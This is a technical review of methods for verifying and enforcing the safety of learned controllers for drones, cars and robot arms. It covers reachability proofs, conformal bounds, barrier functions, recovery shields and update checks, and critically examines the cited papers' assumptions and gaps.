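Wu and colleagues also tested their policies from ten million sampled starting states per task for the full 500 steps, or ten seconds of quadrotor flight, and found no violations. With 95% confidence, the probability of a violation is therefore below about 3 in 10 million for starting states drawn in the same way. In the three-dimensional task, the other methods' policies failed from at least 11% of the sampled states.

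### Beyond the horizon

A finite-horizon proof guarantees nothing after its last step, when the drone may be flying too fast to stop before hitting an obstacle. Engineers can't apply the same proof again from step 50, because the drone may by then have left the starting region that the proof covers. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is clearly weaker than one based on an invariant set.

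The proof does extend to unlimited time if the enclosures stop spreading. Suppose every state in the enclosure at step k + 1 already belongs to the enclosure at step k. If the machine was safe up to that point, it then stays safe forever, by the same induction as for an invariant set. (The supermartingale certificates described earlier also remove the time limit.)

In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) look for such a fixed point and change the controller when verification fails. Their controllers divide the state space into boxes and assign a single action to each. The verifier therefore only has to enclose the motion under a known action, including the motion between decisions, and doesn't need bounds on a network's output.

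A repair may be needed long before the violation, because a fast cart close to the wall cannot stop in time whatever it does. When an enclosure reaches an unsafe state, the software first tries other actions in the last cell before the violation. If none works, it goes back one step and looks for a safe action that can be followed by another, then goes back further if necessary. It records regions where no action helps to avoid searching them again.

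Separate repairs can require different actions in the same cell. A constraint solver therefore looks for one action per cell that satisfies every repair, preferably one close to the original controller's action. Verification then resumes from the earliest step that the changes could affect. Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends with either a verified controller or the answer "unknown".

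In a cruise-control task, the method repaired all five trained controllers and proved them safe for unlimited time. Within the chosen distance, the starting region covered about 96% of the approaching states from which the car could still avoid a collision. Repair and verification took 19 seconds on average and changed 12.6% of the cells, and the mean reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. An alternative method trained the original controllers for another 200,000 steps, but all five still had violations in testing.

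The second task was docking a spacecraft, where the software had to follow the enclosures for more than 850 steps until they all reached the goal. It verified three controllers in 15 to 65 minutes. Before its repair, one of them was safe from only 75.9% of the sampled starting states. The repair changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. The proof covers the craft only until it reaches the docking point, because the method assumes that it is safe once it arrives.

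In the third task, a car controller had no violations in 1,000 simulated runs, but verification failed at the third step. The software repaired the controller in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells, some of which the simulated runs almost never visited. Those cells may have contained a rare danger, or verification may have failed only because the enclosure was too large. With 95% confidence, 1,000 runs without a violation still allow a failure rate of up to 0.3%.

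### Turning model error into a probability

The proofs so far are exact, but they apply to a model of the dynamics. Wu and colleagues approximate the equations of motion with a network that has two layers of 6 to 16 neurons, and their proof does not bound the approximation error. Small errors can matter over many steps. If the model is off by one millimetre at each step and existing errors grow by 10% per step, the prediction can be off by 3 centimetres after 15 steps and by more than a metre after 50.

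If engineers knew a hard limit on the model error, they could enlarge the enclosure by that amount at every step. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) measure the error instead. They train a network to predict the next state, then compare its predictions with 1,000 recorded runs of the policy. Conformal calibration turns the errors into a margin for each step, so that a new run stays within all the margins with probability at least 1 − α. The margin for step 50 comes from errors measured at step 50, so it doesn't include the over-approximation that builds up in a chain of enclosures.

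The software then draws N new starting states. From each, it predicts a single path, adds the margins, and counts the state as verified if the widened path never touches an unsafe region. If V is the number of verified states, the theorem gives

probability of a safe run ≥ (V/N − √(ln(2/δ) / (2N))) · (1 − α) · (1 − δ)

The square root allows for the chance that the N states were unusually favourable, and δ is the probability that this allowance is too small.

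Ma and colleagues used N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Even if all 2,000 states pass, the bound is 0.97 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.83, so the strongest possible guarantee in these experiments allows up to 17% of runs to fail. More verification samples would help little, because α and δ alone limit the bound to 0.855.

The probability in this guarantee covers three sources of chance:

- the starting state of the new run and any randomness in the machine's motion,
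- the selection of the calibration runs,
- the selection of the 2,000 starting states used for verification.

It therefore does not limit the risk from any particular starting state. As with the calibration on whole runs described earlier, the risk can be higher if the set of recorded runs is unlucky, and new runs must use the same policy and distribution of starting states as the recorded ones.

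The theorem also has a gap, because it assumes that the margins hold with 90% probability from *every* starting state, while the calibration method guarantees 90% only on average over starting states. For example, the margins could always hold from 90% of the states and never from the rest. The average still supports a weaker bound. If a share x of starting states passes the check and at most a share α of runs leave the margins, then at least x − α of runs are safe, compared with x(1 − α) in the theorem. With α = 0.1, the difference is negligible for x = 0.97 (0.870 against 0.873) but larger for x = 0.3 (0.20 against 0.27).

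Ma and colleagues trained policies to pass the check by penalizing wide margins and predicted paths that come too close to unsafe states. They lengthened the horizon during training, as Wu and colleagues did. Ma and colleagues compared their method with five others in seven simulated settings, using ten random seeds for each, and reported most of the results as curves.

| Setting | Safety rule | Result for the safety bound |
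|---|---|---|
| Pole balanced on a cart | Pole within 0.2 radians of upright, cart within 2.4 metres of the centre | High for at least 50 steps; no useful bound for the others after 20 |
| Lane following | Within 0.7 metres of the centre, heading within 45 degrees | Better than the others |
| Planar quadrotor | Stay in the area, limit tilt, avoid obstacles | Two others verified for similarly long horizons, but barely moved |
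| 3D quadrotor | The same | The same |
| Planar quadrotor, moving obstacles | Also stay 0.5 metres from the nearest obstacle | One other did as well, but barely moved |
| Car driving to a goal | Avoid hazards and fragile objects | Better than the others |
| Running robot (HalfCheetah) | Stay below a speed limit | Better than the others, two of which earned more reward |

A safety bound should be reported with the policy's reward, because a policy can be safe without doing its task. Some of the quadrotors barely moved, and a drone that hovers in place is easy to verify but doesn't reach its goal. The car was the largest system, with 72 inputs. In all seven settings, the method assumes that the policy observes the state perfectly.

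The theorem covers only the steps within the verified horizon. For longer runs, the only evidence comes from tests, in which Ma and colleagues found very few violations well beyond that horizon.

### Learned reachability functions

Another approach learns a function that scores each state by whether the machine can reach a target safely from there. For each moment t of a run, the software takes the smaller of two numbers: how far inside the target the machine is at t, and its smallest safety margin up to t. The run's score is the largest of these values, so it is positive only if the machine reaches the target without a violation on the way. Reinforcement learning can train a policy and a network that estimates the policy's score, but the network may give a positive score to an unsafe state.

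*Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (2024) checks the learned result using worst-case limits on how quickly nearby states can drift apart. Its test cases included a drone race with 12 state variables, run on real hardware. The limits can greatly overestimate the actual drift. If the distance between two states can grow by up to 10% per step, the limit for states that start 10 centimetres apart reaches 1.7 metres after 30 steps.

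Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, replace the worst case with samples. They simulate pairs of nearby starting states under the same commands and record the largest separation at each step. They then certify a state if its simulated run reaches the target and avoids violations with enough room to spare for that separation. To limit the risk to ε with confidence 1 − β, they use

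N ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/β) + d)

samples, where d is the number of unknowns. With ε = 0.1, β = 0.001 and d = 1, this gives about 158.

The resulting claim is that, with 99.9% confidence, at most 10% of sampled states are both unsafe and certified. If the method certifies only a fifth of the sampled states, for example, up to half of the certified states could be unsafe.

The sample size is also too small for the claim. The formula with d = 1 limits the risk at one time step, but the certificate requires the limits at all 30 steps to hold simultaneously. With 30 unknowns, the same formula requires about 740 samples. As Smith and colleagues point out, the 10% applies to states drawn for verification, not to the states the drone visits in a race.

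During operation, the learned policy flies the drone inside the certified region. Near the region's boundary, the software simulates 158 more starting states within a small ball and shrinks the ball until none of them fails, which can add states that the first check conservatively excluded. Everywhere else, a planner simulates many possible manoeuvres and tries to steer the drone back to a certified region, with no guarantee of safety. The planner also takes over once the drone reaches the target, because the learned policy may not keep it there.

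In 500 simulated races, this combination overtook the opponent safely more often than the learned policy alone, the planner alone, or policies with other safety filters. In a separate timing test, the drone was outside the certified regions and under the planner's control in 38% of steps. The complete calculation averaged 126 milliseconds per step, longer than the 100 milliseconds between control decisions.

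## Barrier functions and backup controllers with a learned dynamics model

A safety proof based on a model is of little use if the model is inaccurate. For example, a drone may carry an unknown load, or a robot's joints may have unmeasured friction. A controller can learn the missing part of the dynamics from data, but it has to move the machine to collect the data, and the machine must stay safe while it does. Controllers usually handle this by putting an error band around the learned model and accepting an action only if it is safe under all dynamics within the band. According to *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025), how to guide such data collection with a known barrier function is an ongoing research question.

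### The barrier condition

A control barrier function h assigns each state a number that is positive inside an invariant set, zero on its edge and negative outside. It limits how fast the machine may approach the edge:

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

The engineer chooses the gain α, which must be positive. If h falls as fast as the condition allows, it follows h₀e^(−αt), which shrinks but never reaches zero. Any permitted action keeps h on or above this curve, so a run that starts inside the set stays there.

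Suppose a system has a position x that must not exceed 1, and the action u is its velocity. With h = 1 − x, the rate of change of h is −u, so with a gain of 1 the condition becomes

u ≤ 1 − x

At x = 0.8, the action may be at most 0.2. If a disturbance can add up to 0.1 to the velocity, the condition must hold for u + 0.1, which lowers the limit to 0.1. A filter that ignored the disturbance could let x rise towards 1.1.

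The condition must hold at every moment, but a digital controller chooses actions only at intervals. An action of 0.2 at x = 0.8 takes x past the limit if the controller holds it for more than a second. Many filters therefore use a version for discrete steps, with η between 0 and 1:

h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) · h(current state)

Each step may then use up at most a share η of the remaining margin.

A function can be positive in safe states and still fail as a barrier function. For the cart, the distance D to the wall fails because the action is an acceleration a, and D shrinks at the rate v whatever the action. Subtracting the braking distance gives a function that works, h = D − v²/(2b). Its rate of change is −v(1 + a/b), which is zero under full braking (a = −b), so the cart always has a permitted action. Finding a valid barrier function is therefore as hard as finding an invariant set.

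### An error band from measurements

Now suppose the velocity is u + d(x), where d is an unknown function, such as the push of a water current. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that can estimate d from noisy measurements. For each x it gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the error band runs from μ − kσ to μ + kσ for a chosen k. The estimate depends on a kernel, a formula for how closely the values of d at two points are related.

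The band is narrow near measurements and wide elsewhere. Suppose σ is 1 everywhere before any measurements, the kernel is Gaussian with a length scale of 1, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. After one measurement, σ is about 0.1 at the measured point, 0.8 one unit away and almost 1 three units away.

The filter uses the worst value in the band. If μ is 0.02 and σ is 0.04 at x = 0.8, a band with k = 2 reaches up to 0.10, so the action may be at most 0.10. If more measurements reduce σ to 0.01, the limit rises to 0.16.

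A band with k = 2 has a confidence level of about 95% at one state chosen in advance. A run visits many states, and a band that covers d at all of them at once has to be wider. The 95% figure also holds only if the kernel and noise level are right. For a given kernel and noise level, σ depends only on where the measurements lie, not on their values, so the band can be narrow and fail to contain d if d varies faster than the kernel implies.

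### Barrier functions in reinforcement learning

*End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) combined barrier functions and Gaussian processes with model-free reinforcement learning. At each step, a filter makes the smallest correction to the policy's action needed to satisfy the barrier condition throughout the Gaussian process's error band. If no action satisfies the condition, the filter picks the one that violates it least.

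The first test of the filter used a simulated pendulum that had to stay within 1 radian of upright, with an initial model whose mass and length were 40% too high. In the second, the policy drove the fourth car in a line of five and had to stay at least 2 metres from the cars ahead and behind, with only a crude model of its own car and the other drivers. The filtered learners had no violations in either task. Without the filter, almost all car-following trials had collisions, even late in training.

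Cheng and colleagues' theorem states that the system stays in the safe set with probability 1 − δ, but the confidence band in their proof holds with that probability only at a single state. With δ = 0.05 and independent errors, the band would hold at all 100 steps of a 100-step run with probability 0.6%. Errors at neighbouring states are closely related, so the real figure is probably much higher, but the proof doesn't establish this. Cheng and colleagues also assume that a valid barrier function is given, which they call a significant assumption.

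Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, measured how much the error band matters. They replaced the Gaussian process with a faster approximation that tends to underestimate uncertainty, so they based the band on recorded prediction errors rather than on the approximation's own uncertainty estimates. The software adjusts the band after each step, with a target of 2% of errors exceeding it.

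They ran the training 100 times on a simulated cart with a pole and 100 times on a simulated quadrotor. With a barrier function but no error band, only 19% of the cart runs and none of the quadrotor runs were free of violations throughout training. With the band, 100% and 98% were. The violations without the band were small, with the lowest value of h averaging −0.013 on the cart and −0.029 on the quadrotor, where h is 1 at the centre of the safe set.

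The 2% error rate is per step, so it does not explain why almost every repetition was safe from start to finish. A likely reason is that an error outside the band usually makes h shrink faster than planned, which causes a violation only near the edge of the safe set.

### Predicting a recovery

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, use a backup controller instead of a barrier function. At each step, their shield predicts what would happen if the machine took the policy's action and then followed the backup controller for N steps. It accepts the action if the machine would very probably stay safe and end up in an invariant set where the backup controller can keep it. Otherwise, the backup controller chooses the action for that step. The policy may therefore take the machine out of the invariant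 set as long as the backup controller can bring it back.

The shield uses one Gaussian process per state variable to predict how that variable changes in a step. After the first predicted step the state is uncertain, and the exact distribution of later states has no simple formula, so the software approximates it at every step with a normal distribution that has the same mean and covariance. Each normal distribution gives an ellipsoid that should contain the state with high probability. All the ellipsoids must lie in the safe set, and the last one must also lie in the invariant set.

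Suppose the wall is at 10 metres, and the models predict that the cart will stop at 9.7 metres if it takes the policy's action and then brakes fully. For a risk of 1 in 10,000, the shield adds a margin of 3.72 standard deviations to the predicted stopping point. If the standard deviation is 5 centimetres, the total is 9.89 metres, and the shield accepts the action. If it is 10 centimetres, the total is past the wall, and the cart brakes.

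The shield could instead simulate many random recoveries, but to show with 99% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 10,000, it would need about 46,000 simulations with no failures. The formula needs no samples, and a stricter limit takes no extra time, but it is still slow. For the pole task with 1,000 data points, Goodall and Belardinelli report 1.7 seconds for selecting an action with a 20-step recovery. If that is the time for a single decision, the shield could not run on a machine that acts many times a second.

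### The lower bound and its assumptions

The theorem limits the risk of each decision to εₜ and adds up the limits with a union bound. At 1 in 10,000 per step, the probability of a safe run is at least 0.98 for 200 steps and 0.90 for 1,000. The theorem assumes that

- the dynamics and the backup controller are Lipschitz continuous, so a small change in the state or action has a limited effect,
- disturbances stay within known limits, and sensor noise is normally distributed with known variance,
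- the backup controller keeps the machine in the invariant set under all disturbances and noise,
- every run starts in the invariant set, which lies entirely within the safe set,
- with probability at least 1 − δ, the error bands of the Gaussian processes hold at every predicted step and for every disturbance,
- and the predicted states are so close to normally distributed that the difference doesn't matter.

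For the error bands, Goodall and Belardinelli rely on a known result that replaces k with

β = B + 4s√(τ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

Here s is the size of the noise, and τ measures how much the data could reveal about the unknown function. With this β, the band holds for all states at once and after any number of measurements. But B must be an upper limit on the unknown function's complexity, as measured by the kernel, and data alone cannot provide such a limit.

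There is also a gap in the proof, so it does not establish the figure of 0.98. A margin of 3.72 standard deviations limits the risk of crossing a single straight boundary at a single predicted step to 1 in 10,000. The pole task has four such boundaries, two for the cart's position and two for the pole's angle. Over a 20-step recovery, the union bound allows a risk of up to 0.8% per decision, and over 200 decisions the bound exceeds 100%. The real risk is probably far lower, since most predicted states are nowhere near a boundary.

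### Results on ten tasks

The table shows the mean reward at the end of training over five random seeds. DMPS is an earlier shield that uses the exact dynamics, and it ran without noise or disturbances. CPO and PPO-Lag need no model and limit violations only in expectation. Their second number is the percentage of runs without a violation. For both shields, this was 100% on every task.

| Task | State variables | Claimed bound | Recovery shield | DMPS | CPO | PPO-Lag |
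|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 0.98 | 200 | 200 | 200; 100 | 188; 91 |
| Pole, second reward | 4 | 0.98 | 31 | 65 | 152; 98 | 171; 81 |
| Car in a valley | 2 | 0.90 | 91 | 81 | −30; 99.5 | 73; 88 |
| Obstacle course 1 | 4 | 0.98 | 32 | 33 | 33; 100 | 33; 100 |
| Obstacle course 2 | 4 | 0.98 | 23 | 20 | 15; 94 | 34; 0 |
| Obstacle course 3 | 4 | 0.98 | 5 | 4 | 9; 90 | 33; 15 |
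| Obstacle course 4 | 4 | 0.98 | 16 | 11 | 9; 92 | 33; 0 |
| Straight road | 2 | 0.99 | 23 | 23 | 23; 97 | 23; 0 |
| Open road | 4 | 0.99 | 24 | 24 | 24; 97 | 24; 7 |
| Hopping robot | 11 | 0.90 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005; 98 | 624; 0 |

The recovery shield usually did about as well as DMPS, although it had to learn the dynamics and cope with noise. Where it scored higher, the difference was mostly within the margin of error. On obstacle course 3, for example, it scored 4.7 (standard error 6.4) and DMPS scored 4.3 (standard error 5.9). Staying safe also reduced reward a lot on some tasks, such as the second pole task.

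These results describe the end of training. Violations occurred early on, when the Gaussian processes had too little data to be well calibrated. The theorem assumes calibrated models, so it does not cover this period, when a machine with unknown dynamics most needs protection. The policies also remained unsafe without the shield, so engineers could not remove it after training.

On the hopping robot, the shield overrode the learned policy at every step, so the policy contributed nothing to the score. The robot scored exactly 1,000 by earning one point per step for staying upright.

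### A shield that works from camera images

An earlier shield by Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), presented in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, makes weaker assumptions about the machine. It receives camera images, learns a neural network model of the environment, and simulates the policy's possible futures in this model. If too many of these futures are unsafe, the shield hands control to a backup policy. The researchers tested it on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a vehicle must reach goals while avoiding hazards.

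The backup policy is also a learned network, and nobody has proved it safe. The guarantee covers only the estimate of the policy's risk. For the estimate to be within 0.1 of the true value with 95% confidence, the shield needs 738 simulated futures. For a 20-step prediction, the learned model's KL divergence from the true dynamics (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) must also be at most 0.0000125 in every state, and nobody can check this without knowing the true dynamics.

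The next table shows the reward and the total number of violations during training, averaged over five seeds. The shielded policy also received a penalty for unsafe behaviour, because without it the policy and the shield tended to conflict at the edge of a hazard. The comparison method uses the same kind of learned model and an adaptive penalty, but no shield.

| Task | Training frames | Shield | Penalty only |
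|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 1 million | 17.3; 9,354 | 19.2; 24,996 |
| PointGoal2 | 1.5 million | 10.6; 29,720 | 15.8; 52,157 |
| CarGoal1 | 1 million | 8.9; 11,423 | 11.2; 28,639 |

The shield cut violations by 43% to 63% but still allowed about one or two per hundred frames. The 2026 shield allowed no violations at the end of training, but it was tested on much simpler tasks and used a backup controller that engineers had designed in advance.

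### Where the backup controller comes from

Goodall and Belardinelli's 2026 shield learns the dynamics, but they designed its backup controllers using the simulators' true dynamics, and its invariant sets do not come from learned models either. Engineers with a real machine would need a model good enough to design the backup controllers.

The invariant sets do not always meet the theorem's assumptions either. In the road tasks, the set contains all speeds up to a limit of 0.01. According to the published equations, the backup controller reduces a speed of 0.01 by only 0.00014 per step, while a disturbance can add up to 0.001. The controller can't guarantee that the speed stays within the limit, although full braking could. In the obstacle tasks, the invariant set is the whole state space, including the obstacles, so it does not lie within the safe set. The backup controller stops the vehicle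 but does not hold its position, so disturbances could slowly push the vehicle into an obstacle.

For the hopping robot, the software tested each candidate set with 256 simulated runs. Even if all 256 succeed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 1.2%. The resulting set was tiny compared with the robot's normal range of motion, so the shield never let the policy act.

A better backup controller can enlarge the region in which the policy may act. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) use reinforcement learning to train the backup controller to reach a small, proven invariant set quickly and safely. The learned controller needs no proof of its own, because the filter simulates the recovery from each state and excludes the state from the permitted region if the simulated recovery fails.

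They tested this on a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables, which had to follow a vertical loop while staying below a ceiling. Learning the backup controller raised the share of relevant states with a successful recovery from 60% to 84%, and from 35.5% to 69.3% near the ceiling. The typical position error fell from 1.34 to 0.59 metres. There were no violations across ten seeds, with 1,000 test runs for each.

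However, Yun and colleagues assume known dynamics. Combining their method with the recovery shield is difficult because the shield's formula for the ellipsoids works only for simple backup controllers, such as linear ones. With a neural network as the backup, the shield would have to use sampling again.

### Smoothness, noise and dimensions

Sudden changes in the dynamics violate the smoothness assumption. Suppose the cart has always braked on a dry floor and now approaches a patch of ice. The data end at the edge of the ice, and a smooth kernel treats states a centimetre apart as almost identical, so the Gaussian process predicts normal braking with a narrow error band just past the edge, where the brakes stop working. A walking robot's dynamics change in a similar way every time its foot hits the ground.

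An error in the assumed noise level also has a large effect. If the true standard deviation of a prediction is twice the assumed one, a margin of 3.72 assumed standard deviations is only 1.86 true ones, and the risk of crossing a boundary rises from 0.01% to 3.1%.

Goodall and Belardinelli checked whether predicted states follow a normal distribution by drawing 5,000 samples per step from the learned model. On obstacle course 1, the samples failed a normality test at 13 of 21 steps. Most of the deviations were small, and a test with this many samples detects even slight ones. But the shield depends on events with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and 5,000 samples are too few to show how often those occur. The samples also come from the learned model, so they cannot reveal errors in it.

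The computation time for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of data points, so ten times as much data takes about 1,000 times as long. Approximations that summarise the data with a smaller set of points reduce this time, but machines with more state variables also need more data. Covering a range with five points per variable takes 625 points for four variables and almost 49 million for eleven. A controller can use fewer points because it needs data only for states the machine reaches, but Goodall and Belardinelli still expect the computation to become demanding beyond about 20 state variables. In their experiments, the learned policy was able to act only on tasks with at most four state variables.

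## Checking policy updates instead of actions on a simulated robot arm

Further training invalidates a proof about a policy, so engineers would have to repeat the proof after each of thousands of updates. An update check avoids this by doing most of the verification in advance. It determines how far the network's weights can move before the policy could become unsafe, then accepts any update that stays within this distance.

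Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, tests a distance check on policy updates using a simulated point-shaped robot and a simulated two-joint robot arm. The check is sound if one constant is correct, but the experiments on the arm only estimated it. Building on a companion theory paper, Scrivens also argues that learned classifiers, which predict from examples whether an update is safe, cannot do the same job. This argument relies on an assumption that fails wherever the distance check works.

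### A safe distance around the current policy

Suppose the cart's policy has a single weight w, the position at which it starts to brake fully. The wall is at 10 metres and the cart approaches at 2 metres per second, so it needs one metre to stop. With w = 8.7 it stops at 9.7 metres, 0.3 metres short of the wall. Changing w moves the stopping point by the same amount, so any change of less than 0.3 metres is known to be safe without another simulation.

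A network has many weights. The size of an update is then the distance ‖θ − θ₀‖ between the old weights θ₀ and the new weights θ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The check needs two more numbers:

- the safety margin m, which is the smallest distance between the robot and any obstacle under the old policy,
- a Lipschitz constant L, which bounds how far the robot's path can shift per unit of change in the weights.

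At every moment of a run, the robot's new position is at most L‖θ − θ₀‖ from its old one. If

‖θ − θ₀‖ < m/L

the shift is smaller than m, so the robot cannot reach an obstacle. The accepted policies form a ball of radius m/L around the old one.

In the first experiment, the robot travels between a start and a target in a square area with three circular obstacles, and its policy has 240 weights. Scrivens searched 5,000 random networks and kept the one with the best margin, 0.3260. To estimate L, Scrivens changed the weights in 300 different ways, measured the response to each change, and multiplied the largest ratio by 2.5. This gave L = 44.57 and a radius of

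0.3260 / 44.57 = 0.0073

If all 240 weights change by the same amount, each can change by less than 0.0005. Checking an update takes about 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 milliseconds for a safety test in simulation.

### Moving the ball during training

Training soon reaches the edge of such a small ball. Scrivens therefore verifies a policy inside the ball and puts a new ball around it, a procedure called ball chaining. Each round has four steps:

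1. Simulate the current policy and measure its margin.
2. Estimate L near this policy and compute the radius.
3. Propose small updates that improve performance, and accept those that stay inside the ball.
4. Simulate the best accepted policy to confirm that it is safe, and make it the centre of the next ball.

The simulation in step 4 is necessary because the old ball guarantees only that the new centre has some margin, which may be very small, and because the constant can be different at the new centre.

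Ten rounds of 50 updates improved the point robot's score by 10.4% ± 0.4% over five seeds. The weights ended up about 3.5 times as far from their starting point as the first radius would have allowed. In the run that Scrivens reports in detail, the margin fell from 0.357 to 0.050.

A chain can stall, although Scrivens calls this improvement "unbounded". If each radius is half the previous one, the weights can't move more than twice the first radius in total, however many rounds follow. Scrivens does list shrinking margins as a limitation.

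The speed of the check also matters less than it seems, because every update already requires simulations. Step 3 simulates slightly altered policies to find a direction of improvement, and a related experiment used ten of them for each update. A safety test in simulation would therefore add less to the total computing time than the comparison with 0.01 milliseconds suggests.

### Results on the arm

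The arm comes from Reacher-v4, a standard task in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The policy, which has 496 weights, receives 11 measurements and sets the torques at two joints to bring the fingertip to a target. Scrivens ran ten rounds of 40 updates on the plain task, then repeated the experiment with two circular zones that the arm had to avoid. The table shows one run of each, with the mean reward, the margin and the radius.

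| Round | Plain task | With obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −11.9; 2.88; 0.074 | −11.8; 0.046; 0.084 |
| 4 | −9.9; 3.69; 0.302 | −10.0; 0.029; 0.192 |
| 6 | −9.6; 3.78; 0.476 | −9.8; 0.007; 0.055 |
| 10 | −8.7; 5.61; 0.780 | −9.8; 0.001; 0.005 |

On the plain task, the mean reward rose by 4.31 ± 0.08 over five seeds, and the check accepted no unsafe policies. The weights moved a distance of about 17 times the first radius.

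A policy counts as safe on this task if its mean reward is at least −20. According to the Farama Foundation, which maintains the task's software, the reward consists of penalties for the fingertip's distance from the target and for control effort. The threshold therefore sets a minimum standard of performance and has no direct connection to physical safety. Scrivens reports episodes of 500 steps, but the Farama Foundation's page for this version of the task describes episodes of 50. Over 50 steps, a reward of −20 averages −0.4 per step, which an arm could achieve by staying still with its fingertip 40 centimetres from the target.

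This definition also makes the check easy to pass. The updates move the policy in the direction that raises the reward, and a higher reward puts the policy further from the threshold, so the margin nearly doubled and the balls grew. On this task, a check that accepted every update might have done just as well.

The obstacles create a conflict between reward and safety. The reward still rose by 3.21 ± 0.02, but Scrivens reports 6 false acceptances in 400 checks for one seed and none for the other four. Those counts give a mean of 1.2 per seed, but the paper reports 1.4. Counts of 6, 1, 0, 0 and 0 would fit both that mean and the reported standard deviation of 2.6. In that case, only three seeds were free of false acceptances. Five seeds are too few to estimate how often such errors occur.

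Six errors in 400 checks is an error rate of 1.5%. The false-acceptance rate could be much higher, because it is a share of only the unsafe proposals, and Scrivens does not report how many of the 400 were unsafe.

In the run shown in the table, the margin shrank from 0.046 to 0.001 as the updates pushed the arm towards the obstacles. The reward did not improve after the sixth round. By the tenth, the ball was so small that the policy could hardly change.

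### A measured constant is not a bound

If m and L are correct, a false acceptance is impossible, so the six errors show that at least one of the two was wrong. L is more likely to be wrong because, on all the MuJoCo tasks, it was set to 2.5 times the largest measured value, with no proof that the true constant was lower.

Dividing each margin in the table by its radius gives the constant used in that round. With obstacles, the constant fell from about 0.55 in the first round to 0.15 in the fourth, so the radius more than doubled even though the margin shrank by over a third. If the fourth-round estimate of the constant was too low, the larger ball was unsafe.

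Random tests can easily miss the most sensitive direction, but training could move the weights straight along it. Suppose the robot's path depends on only one combination of the 240 weights, with all of them contributing about equally. A random change typically has only about 6% of its length in that direction, and even the best aligned of 250 random changes would have about 19%. Multiplying the resulting estimate by 2.5 would still give less than half of the true constant. Changing one weight at a time would not help, since each change would also have only about 6% of its length in the sensitive direction.

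Keslin (2026) explains in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* that, in general, samples that do not cover the whole space give only a lower bound on a Lipschitz constant. The distance check needs an upper bound, which these samples cannot give because the steepest change may lie in an unsampled region.

Scrivens also used formulas to calculate constants for the point robot and presented them as proved. For a policy with 240 weights, two methods gave constants of 112 and 3,227, about 13 and 378 times the measured value. With a margin of 0.326, the radius would be 0.0029 or 0.0001, respectively. For a network with 17,408 weights, the less conservative method gave a constant of 6,533 and a radius of 0.00003. Scrivens reports no such constants for the arm.

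Even these derivations have gaps. The formula that gives 3,227 bounds the change in the network's output, which is the force on the robot, but the safety argument requires a bound on the robot's path. The method that gives 112 follows the sensitivity along the path of one policy. The check requires a constant that holds for every policy in the ball, and the published proof does not cover the step from one policy to all of them.

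Constants that hold for a whole run tend to be huge because small differences can grow at every step. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) derives a bound on how strongly the total reward depends on the starting state, which can grow exponentially with the length of the run. If a difference grows by 10% per step, it is about 190 million times as large after the 200 steps of a point-robot test. Updating the weights has a similar effect because it changes the first action and therefore every later state.

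Some learned controllers do behave this way. *GIFT* (2026) found that policies trained for reward alone with the algorithm SAC produced chaotic motion, in which small differences grow over time. According to *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (2023) found that the long-run reward may have no finite Lipschitz constant with respect to policy changes if differences grow faster than the discount factor shrinks later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 and differences that grow by about 10% per step, making an update 1,000 times smaller only halves the bound on its effect. A run of limited length can still have a finite constant, but the resulting ball may be too small to use.

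### What the tests covered

In the main test of the distance check on the point robot, Scrivens proposed 500 random updates. The check accepted all 500, and all were safe, so the test could not show whether the check would reject an unsafe update.

These updates were also 30 times smaller than those used to test the classifiers. The larger updates typically had a length of 0.155, or 21 times the radius, so the distance check rejected them all. Out of 200 updates of that size, two other methods that simulated each update in full accepted 37 and 78 safe updates and no unsafe ones. The distance check also accepted no unsafe updates, but only because it rejected all 200.

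In a separate test, Scrivens drew 200 random policies from inside the ball, and all were safe. With 95% confidence, at most 1.5% of policies in the ball are unsafe. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the limit is about 6% because the test used only 50 samples. Both limits apply to policies drawn at random, so they do not cover the particular directions in which training might move the policy.

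The guarantee also covers only a fixed set of scenarios. For the point robot, these were 100 pairs of start and target positions, and the MuJoCo evaluations used ten episodes. Safety in these scenarios does not ensure safety in others. For example, the cart policy that starts braking at 8.7 metres is safe at 2 metres per second, but at 3 metres per second the cart needs 2.25 metres to stop and hits the wall. This failure could not be detected from any margin measured at the lower speed. Success in 100 random scenarios would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 3% in new ones, even if Scrivens had not chosen the point robot's policy for its margin in simulation.

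A new obstacle invalidates the measured margin as well. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) address this problem for barrier certificates, which prove that a system's paths avoid unsafe regions, in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*. Their method keeps the original certificate and policy wherever nothing has changed. Near the new obstacle, it first adjusts the certificate, then changes the policy too if needed, and retrains locally as a last resort. The repaired policies performed 16.2% worse than the originals.

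### A limit on classifiers

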